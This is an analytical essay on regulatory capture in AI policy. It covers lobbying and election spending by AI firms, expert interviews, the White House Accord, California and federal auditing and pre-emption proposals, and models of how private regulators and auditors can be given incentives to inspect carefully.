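### Why industries often get their way

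The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often welcome regulation because they can use it to their advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Industries tend to win fights over regulation because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. Suppose a weak rule saves five AI developers $100 million each and costs 130 million households $10 each. Society loses $800 million overall. Each developer would pay lobbyists to get the rule passed, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon reading a bill to save $10. Concentrated industries also find it easier to organise. If 500 equal firms shared the same $500 million, each would get only $1 million and might leave the lobbying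 to the others.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models a Congress that relies on an agency to find out what a firm knows about its own costs. The agency may find evidence, which it can hide but not invent. Suppose Congress will exempt a developer from a safety requirement if complying would cost $200 million, but not if it would cost $50 million. Agency officials discover that the true cost is $50 million. If they keep quiet and Congress grants the exemption, the developer saves $50 million, so it has a reason to reward them, perhaps with well-paid jobs later.

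Let R be what the firm gains from silence and k the value to officials of each dollar the firm spends on them. Officials will report what they find only if Congress rewards them with at least k · R. If k is 0.2, that comes to $10 million in this example, far more than any legislature pays its civil servants. Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should reduce R, so that less money depends on what the agency reveals. For instance, Congress could apply the requirement to every developer regardless of cost. This would sometimes be wasteful, but the firm would no longer gain anything from the officials' silence.

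AI regulators depend heavily on companies for information. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel warns that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private employers pay more, and that some risks may be foreseeable only to people close to frontier development.

Officials may also adopt an industry's outlook even when they gain nothing from doing so. The law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture. He thought officials were more likely to side with people they identify with, know socially or look up to. An official who admires AI founders might come to believe that only people who build models can judge their dangers. Cultural capture is hard to detect because it can happen without payments or reportable meetings.

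### Weaker rules and higher barriers

Companies can benefit from rules that are too weak or that keep out competitors. Stigler emphasised barriers to entry. Later work by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and others also covers "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens the rules that restrain it. Weak rules are most dangerous for outsiders, who have no other protection. Barriers to entry mainly hurt customers by leaving them fewer sellers to choose from.

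Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits. That is 20 cents per user for a company with 100 million users and $20 per user for one with a million. If the law drives out small rivals and brings the large company an extra $30 million a year, the company is $10 million better off after paying for its audits, so it has a reason to support the law. It would gain the same amount whether the audits prevented disasters or achieved nothing, so the public can't tell from its support whether the law is good.

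A barrier of this size would hardly matter to frontier developers, who already spend billions of dollars on compute, but it could matter a great deal to a start-up or a university that publishes open-weight models.

### How to recognise capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection that Carpenter edited with the historian David Moss, sets a demanding test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should show three things:

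1. What the public interest required.
2. That policy moved away from it, towards the industry's interests.
3. That the industry intended this and caused it.

The third part is often the hardest. Suppose the Senate rejects a bill to license AI developers by 60 to 40 after companies lobby against it. If 58 senators opposed the bill before the lobbying began, the companies got the result they wanted but didn't cause it.

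The test also excludes failures that have nothing to do with industry. Legislators may pass a useless law because they misunderstand the technology, or pass nothing because they are busy with something else.

### What experts saw in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers early evidence on how companies influence American AI policy. The researchers held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

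| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers through funding and access to compute | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical expertise and famous executives | 7 |
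| Media capture | Influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies such as standards committees | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Five other channels, including the movement of staff between companies and government, came up in three to six interviews each.

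Companies can set the agenda simply by warning that regulation would help China win an AI race. They also publish their own safety policies, which may become the starting point for legislation. One expert complained that companies like to argue about technical details, which they know far more about than officials do. Focusing on these details also shuts out citizens' groups that lack engineers.

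Most of the interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about barriers to entry, which only three discussed. One said the concern about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They did the interviews before most of the recent growth in lobbying and election spending.

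### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI to find out whether businesses dominate the evidence that reaches regulators.

Businesses submitted more comments than any other group but cited fewer sources. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave some legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

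Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies overwhelm regulators with information. But citations are only one kind of evidence, and a developer may describe how its own systems work without citing anything. The regulator may have no way to check that description. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of those citations were to papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

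The study also doesn't measure whether comments changed any rules. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. They also repeat Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences even if the group hasn't captured the regulator.

### Money for lobbyists

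Companies also influence policy through lobbying, which doesn't take place on a public docket. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The industry was then facing criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

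The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, which is less than POGO's total. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't obviously explain the gap.

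The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and, for Anthropic, Quartz (2026). The 2026 figures come from Infobae, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). A dash means these sources give no figure.

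| Company | All of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Google | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | – | 2.7 | – |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | – | – | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their lobbying spending but still spend much less than Meta. Much of Meta's lobbying concerns subjects other than AI, such as privacy and children's safety online. Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 spending higher, at $6 million, and either figure is many times what the company spent in 2024.

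Lobbying is very cheap for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about one cent on lobbying for every $100 of revenue in the third quarter. If a small change in a law could save a developer $100 million, even a 3 percent chance of getting it would be worth spending $2 million on lobbyists.

The amounts also leave out a lot, such as what companies spend on advertising or give to think tanks. The number of lobbyists is another indication of scale. Fortune (2026) reports that six technology and AI companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. Many of them represent businesses that use AI or fear competition from it.

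Companies must report which subjects they lobbied on but not what they asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) lists safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information among OpenAI's subjects. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly supported strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell there. Treating their combined spending as the industry's influence would hide this disagreement. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company that lists a bill may support some parts of it and oppose others.

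### Money for elections

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that it had raised more than $100 million by late 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The group generally opposes AI regulation. An affiliated organisation announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal standard that would override state laws. Meta also set up two super PACs.

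Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. The group argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress and help China. The act was amended but still became law.

Some AI money supports the other side. OraCore's *AI companies should stop pretending midterm spending is neutral* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI policy, but criticises the donation as a political bet by a company with an interest in the result. The opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised at least five times as much by the end of 2025.

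Control of the House is a poor measure of Leading the Future's success, because the group supports individual candidates rather than one party. Still, the Democrats' victory there in November 2026 suggests that the industry's spending didn't secure a friendly majority, since their House leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

Even a count of winning candidates could overstate a political group's influence, because these groups often support people who would have won anyway. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates and 36 of them win. If independent forecasters expected 35 to win before the campaign began, the group's spending may have added only one seat. A better study would compare close races with and without the group's spending.

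Campaign money can also influence politicians it doesn't target. A legislator who has seen millions of dollars spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. According to an analysis quoted by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, the industry wants to "discipline candidates who might restrain their power". Any such effect would not appear in election results, so a researcher would have to look for bills that legislators dropped or never introduced.

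### Moving between companies and government

People also move between AI companies and government, a pattern often called the revolving door. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave examples from 2023 and 2024. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

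Neither example proves that the person's old job changed a decision, and the experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Some expected it to matter more once governments had rules to enforce. Companies will want to hire the people who wrote those rules because they will know best how to interpret them.

It isn't clear how the prospect of a job at an AI company affects an official's work. The official may avoid offending the company, but could also become more valuable to employers by writing strict, complicated rules that few other people understand.

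People who move from AI companies into government bring knowledge that governments badly need. A former safety researcher may notice that a company has left something important out of its report. But the same person may share the company's assumptions, have friends there or own shares in it. Ethics officials could require new recruits to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employers, but one of Wei and colleagues' experts warned that these officials often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

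Companies can influence government offices by funding advisers who work there. These advisers may help legislators avoid rules that make no technical sense. One interviewee observed that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to favour the most extreme regulations. This could mean that the advisers are biased or that some of the extreme proposals were badly designed.

### Applying the test

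In several recent disputes, the companies' intentions are clear, but the evidence that they caused the outcome isn't.

| Dispute | What companies wanted | What happened | What a charge of capture would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws | Major AI companies favoured one federal standard | Congress dropped the ban in 2025, and President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws | Evidence that companies changed Trump's position |
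| Chip sales to China | Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips there | The White House reversed its ban | Proof that the ban served the public and that lobbying ended it |
| RAISE Act | Leading the Future opposed it | New York passed it after amendments | Evidence of who obtained the amendments and whether they weakened protection |
| White House accord | Six companies agreed to voluntary controls and outside audits | The accord has no legal force | Evidence that the government would otherwise have adopted binding rules |

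AI companies' efforts to block state AI laws have only partly succeeded. According to Bloomberg Government, Trump's allies attached a ten-year ban on such laws to the 2025 tax bill, but Congress removed it at the last minute. Trump's order in December gave companies part of what they wanted, but the order alone can't stop states from enforcing their laws, and a later president could withdraw it.

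The cryptocurrency industry had a similar disappointment. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* reports that Coinbase and Ripple together spent $18 million on lobbying between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while the industry's donors gave more than $88 million to Trump's main super PAC. The bill the industry wanted most still failed in the Senate in September, by 49 votes to 50. The article argues that the industry gained a great deal anyway, because Trump replaced its regulators and closed the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team.

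Companies may also spend more on lobbying because the government has become stricter. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) links part of this year's increase to the government's decision in June to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model. If officials threaten tough rules but adopt moderate ones after companies lobby, the lobbying may have weakened the rules, or the officials may have always intended to compromise. Comparing drafts of the rules from before and after the companies' meetings with officials would help distinguish these explanations.

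Defining the public interest is difficult too. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews wanted it to prevent harm, but some also wanted it to encourage innovation or protect competitiveness. Someone who cares most about preventing catastrophe may see a ban on state laws as capture, while someone who cares most about start-ups may see a state's licensing law the same way.

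### The argument about motives

Critics accuse AI companies of wanting both too little regulation and too much. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, says in Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. He exaggerates, given Anthropic's $20 million on the other side. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in PYMNTS's article that companies lobby as much to prevent regulation as to win government support for their business.

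David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. Dario Amodei responded with a blog post that emphasised the company's cooperation with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic has also supported laws that exempt small developers, which is hard to explain if its main aim is to keep out start-ups. It could still gain if such laws restrain its largest rivals.

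*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether technology companies often seek barriers to entry, arguing that they have rarely lobbied for them in recent decades. It predicts that other groups will also try to capture an AI regulator, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens. A rule that only lawyers may check contracts, for example, might protect clients from mistakes or just protect lawyers from cheaper competition.

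A company that wants no regulation can use accusations of regulatory capture as a lobbying tactic, claiming that its rivals support a safety law only to protect themselves. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, including those by Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped fund Leading the Future.

The experts interviewed disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. One thought some companies really care about public safety. Others suggested that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces rivals to catch up, or that they want to look good when a competitor is unpopular. A company may also want common limits because it fears falling behind if it slows down alone, as in the race models.

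A company can have several of these motives at once. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances between "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that benefited from American states' bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers made more money when legal shops were closed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that such alliances needn't be cynical. Both groups can exist within one AI company, where safety researchers may support a law because they fear a catastrophe and executives may support it because they expect it to help sales.

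Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A company's private requests would therefore reveal more about its motives than its speeches do. If companies had to disclose the amendments they proposed when lobbying, voters could see whether a developer that praised a safety law had also asked for the exemptions that weakened it.

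## Do rules shaped by the largest developers make AI safer?

A company's support doesn't show whether a rule is good, so it is more useful to look at what the rule makes companies do, whom it covers and who can punish those who break it.

Rules can fail in two ways. Some are too weak to change anyone's behaviour. If every large developer already spends $50 million a year on testing, a law that requires $30 million won't make them spend more, although they can then advertise that they obey it. Others cost enough to keep rivals out but don't make AI safer, such as a requirement to file thousands of pages that no official reads. A law fails in both ways if the largest developers already comply and small ones can't afford to.

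### When a weak rule backfires

A weak rule may reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) models a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to one specialist firm, which adapts it for a particular use. The paper finds that a low minimum standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

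Suppose that without any law, the developer does six units of safety work and the specialist adds four, for a total of ten. If the developer did only two units, the specialist would still add four, and the product would be much less safe and sell badly. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to bring the combined total to eight. The developer can cut its own work to two units because the specialist must add six. The developer saves four units of work, while the product loses only two units of safety. A stricter standard that covers both firms can prevent this and leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its share.

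Tsoy's later model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider doesn't produce this effect. In that model, minimum standards increase spending on safety whether they apply to the provider or the agencies. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and its omission of competition between the specialist firms and the details of bargaining. Another reason may be that Tsoy's agencies often make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so a law gives the provider less opportunity to shift work onto them. But strict standards also reduce profits in Tsoy's model, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

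Safety demands can help newcomers compete with established companies. Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) study a market where an unsafe model damages a large company's reputation more than a newcomer's. The large company has to give up some performance for safety, so a newcomer needs much less data to match it. For example, if safety work lowers the large company's score on customers' tasks from 90 to 84, the newcomer only has to reach 84. But the newcomer is able to enter the market partly because it is less careful. A law that exempts small developers gives them a similar advantage, while a law that sets the same standard for everybody removes that advantage.

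### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence* (2026), each company promised four things:

1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
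2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of its board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The accord is voluntary, and it says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. A company could therefore hire an auditor who checks very little and still keep its promises. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so outside audits and board committees are probably the main changes. The accord also sets no limit on speed, as Gan objects.

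The promises might still have some indirect legal force. California is suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safety practices, and a company that signed the accord and ignored it would risk a similar lawsuit.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which makes the accord a form of self-regulation. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

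The government has another set of rules that the public can't read. In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials discussed the scheme with the largest companies in August but kept the details private, and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could see it while writing its own rules. Even a voluntary standard can be a barrier to entry if only established companies know what it says, because a newcomer can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen.

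### California's laws on auditors

California enacted two laws in September 2026 about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out, by January 2028, how to choose and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these bodies.

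CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill changed a great deal in the legislature. In the first version, the state's attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The non-profit Fathom proposed the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* for a similar exchange, in which developers that volunteer for private oversight would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

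That protection could have saved developers a lot of money. Suppose injured people bring $100 million of claims against a developer each year and win $60 million. If the presumption cut their winnings to $20 million, the developer would be willing to spend up to $40 million a year on a certificate, even one that prevented no accidents. Certifiers would then have a strong reason to sell certificates with lenient requirements. The attorney general was supposed to prevent this by approving each certifier's plan and setting rules on conflicts of interest.

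Legislators removed the presumption and proposed a new state commission instead. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written one set of standards for compliance with California law and a more demanding set for best practice. Legislators then dropped the commission as well. The final law does not protect developers from victims' claims, but it creates no new body with the power to set standards.

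The other law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state. From January 2029, two years later than an earlier version proposed, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. An analysis of the 2025 version by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined a covered audit as one that another state law requires, so the register matters only as far as California requires audits.

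AB 1405 also became less strict about auditors' jobs. The earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job at the company during the audit, and to audit a company if they have an interest likely to affect their judgement. Auditors could therefore apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The change might help a small profession recruit people who understand frontier models, but it also gives auditors a reason to please the companies they inspect.

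### Illinois and the European Union

Several states now require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois, under SB 315, is the only state that Crowell & Moring mentions as requiring safety audits. If its auditors turn out to be independent, Illinois would be the first state to require regular outside checks on frontier developers.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one accepted way to fulfil those duties. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting developers and many others, so companies helped shape it. But the Commission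 can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. This mostly delays protection for people assessed by AI systems. The duties on developers of general-purpose models had already begun in 2025.

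### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model's release or use, a power that neither the accord nor the California laws provide. Mother Jones, relying on a report by Politico, describes three limits on that power:

- The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of leaving more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or of causing damage above $1 billion.
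- The danger must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use.

California's 2025 frontier law uses the same numbers as Anthropic's draft to define a catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a federal bill drafted in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, uses them too. In both, the definition determines which dangers developers must plan for, whereas in Anthropic's draft it determines when the government may step in.

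The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than the numbers do. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, yet officials might struggle to convince a court that the danger is imminent. They would have a much easier case if a model were about to shut down a hospital's computers and seriously injure 60 patients.

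The draft relies on other laws to address most harm to outsiders. A voice-cloning model that helped criminals steal $5 billion from pensioners would fall outside all three categories. This exclusion is reasonable for an emergency power, because the government can prosecute fraudsters without taking a model away from everyone else. But it would leave a serious gap if the bill also stopped states from passing stronger laws, as Mother Jones warns it could.

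### Can Washington override the states?

Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. By December 2026 Congress had passed no statute that overrides state AI laws in general, though the Trump administration had tried several other routes:

- Trump's December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws in court also threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money.
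- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), it said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their products.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted wherever they conflict with federal rules.

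Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says neither the president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws. But pressure can change those laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any judge had decided xAI's and the Justice Department's lawsuits against it. EPIC says the new version removes important safety and testing requirements.

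The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a co-sponsor. It grew out of their June draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer groups rejected that draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quotes California congressman Sam Liccardo as saying that both large developers and safety advocates support federal rules on disclosure and auditing.

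Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but none of the three speakers at a debate on 1 December was confident that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

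Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national rule. If complying with each state's law costs $200,000, complying with fifty different laws costs $10 million. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would put a firm with $5 million in revenue out of business. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made the same point at the debate. But a national rule need not be weak, and a three-year freeze prevents states from responding to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

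The proposals' distinction between developing AI and using it also matters for outsiders. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, so a law about how businesses use AI wouldn't have covered it. If Congress barred states from regulating development without setting a strong rule of its own, the remaining laws would mostly bind the businesses that adapt models, an arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model.

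### Which developers a threshold catches

Most of these rules spare small developers. The strictest duties in the June draft, for example, applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that had trained the most powerful models. This makes sense for harm to buyers, because a developer with 1,000 customers can hurt far fewer people than one with 100 million. It makes less sense for catastrophes, because a single malicious user could make a pathogen with help from a small developer's model.

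Capable models also get cheaper. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in two years, and a company with $50 million in revenue, far below the threshold, could afford it.

A threshold based on computing power has different faults. As the frontier advances, the threshold covers more small firms whose models are no longer exceptional. It can also miss strong models. Ball points out that some models trained to reason step by step were plainly at the frontier, but thresholds written before developers learned this method would have missed them. The improvement came from extra training of an existing model, which the rule writers hadn't anticipated.

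Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, and the rules would also cover models that companies use only internally. That would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, but it could still miss a small company with a dangerous model. A law could use revenue to decide which companies pay for regular audits, and use test results to decide which models need strong safeguards. The FRONTIER Act seems to combine the two ideas. Saxena writes that it sets duties according to what a system can do, while Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says they depend on the developer's size.

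### Buying oversight from a private regulator

Some of these laws borrow from an idea called regulatory markets. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the details to industry lets companies make choices that belong to voters. They propose to divide the work:

1. The government decides on a result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI.
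2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve it.
3. Each company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator.
4. The government audits the regulators and enforces rules that keep them honest.

The private regulators compete, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. They could also work in several countries and adapt to each government's targets. Clark works at Anthropic, so the proposal comes from inside a large developer, though he and Hadfield first published it in 2019, before Anthropic existed. They don't claim it would work everywhere.

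Competition between regulators could fail as it did at New York's garages, where inspectors won customers by passing dirty cars. The government's audits are supposed to prevent that, and they can where results are frequent and measurable. If one regulator's customers suffer twice as much fraud as another's, officials will notice. But officials can't measure how many pandemics each regulator has prevented, so for catastrophic risks they would have to judge a regulator's methods, which takes the expertise that the system was meant to make unnecessary.

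### Paying inspectors to look

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government should pay private regulators so that they inspect carefully. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good inspections. Developers see that choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. Some developers always take them, some never do, and some do only if they expect a good inspection.

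The government could pay a regulator a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches. Or it could use what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, which pay the regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. The table shows a regulator's profit per developer in millions of dollars. As in the model, a careless inspection costs nothing and catches nobody. The other figures are invented. The government pays $3 million, and a careful inspection costs $1 million and catches 80 percent of unsafe developers.

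| Developer's behaviour | Bounty, careful inspection | Bounty, careless inspection | Vigilant, careful inspection | Vigilant, careless inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never safe | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Safe only if inspection is careful | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The developers that are safe only under careful inspection matter most, because inspection changes what they do. With a bounty, a regulator that inspects them carefully loses money because they behave well and it catches nobody. It therefore stops inspecting them carefully, and they cut corners again. With vigilant incentives, the regulator earns $2 million if it keeps them safe and nothing if it doesn't.

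These payments work only if the government finds out about the cases a regulator misses. Suppose it discovers a fraction q of them. A careless regulator then earns 3(1 − q) million dollars on average from a developer that cuts corners, compared with 2 million for inspecting carefully. Careful inspection pays better only if q is more than a third. Officials might discover that many of the missed cases when chatbots give bad financial advice, because customers complain. They are less likely to do so when a developer neglects to test whether its model could help make a pathogen, since the mistake might never be noticed.

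Bova and colleagues also warn against paying regulators too generously when the risks are small, because they would then slow down harmless work. They find that a regulatory market balances safety and speed better than direct government regulation when the size of the risk is uncertain, but only if the government keeps a strong ability to monitor developers itself.

### Who hires the auditor

In the new American rules, the developer generally hires its own auditor.

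| Rule | Must developers have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who oversees auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies have promised one | The company | Nobody outside the company |
| SB 813 | No | A company that wants an assessment | A California agency |
| AB 1405 | Only if another state law requires it | Depends on the other law | A California agency |
| June federal draft | Yes, every six months for the largest developers | The developer, from a licensed list | A Commerce Department office |

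The June draft would have given auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, and developers that broke the rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a developer might not rehire an auditor who used that access aggressively, and with an audit every six months, it would have two chances a year to choose a more agreeable one.

The Gujarat experiment removed that pressure by paying auditors from a central fund and having someone other than the inspected firm assign them. None of the rules in the table does this. Fiefia said at the December debate that Utah was considering how to avoid conflicts of interest, without expanding the government, when companies select and pay their own auditors.

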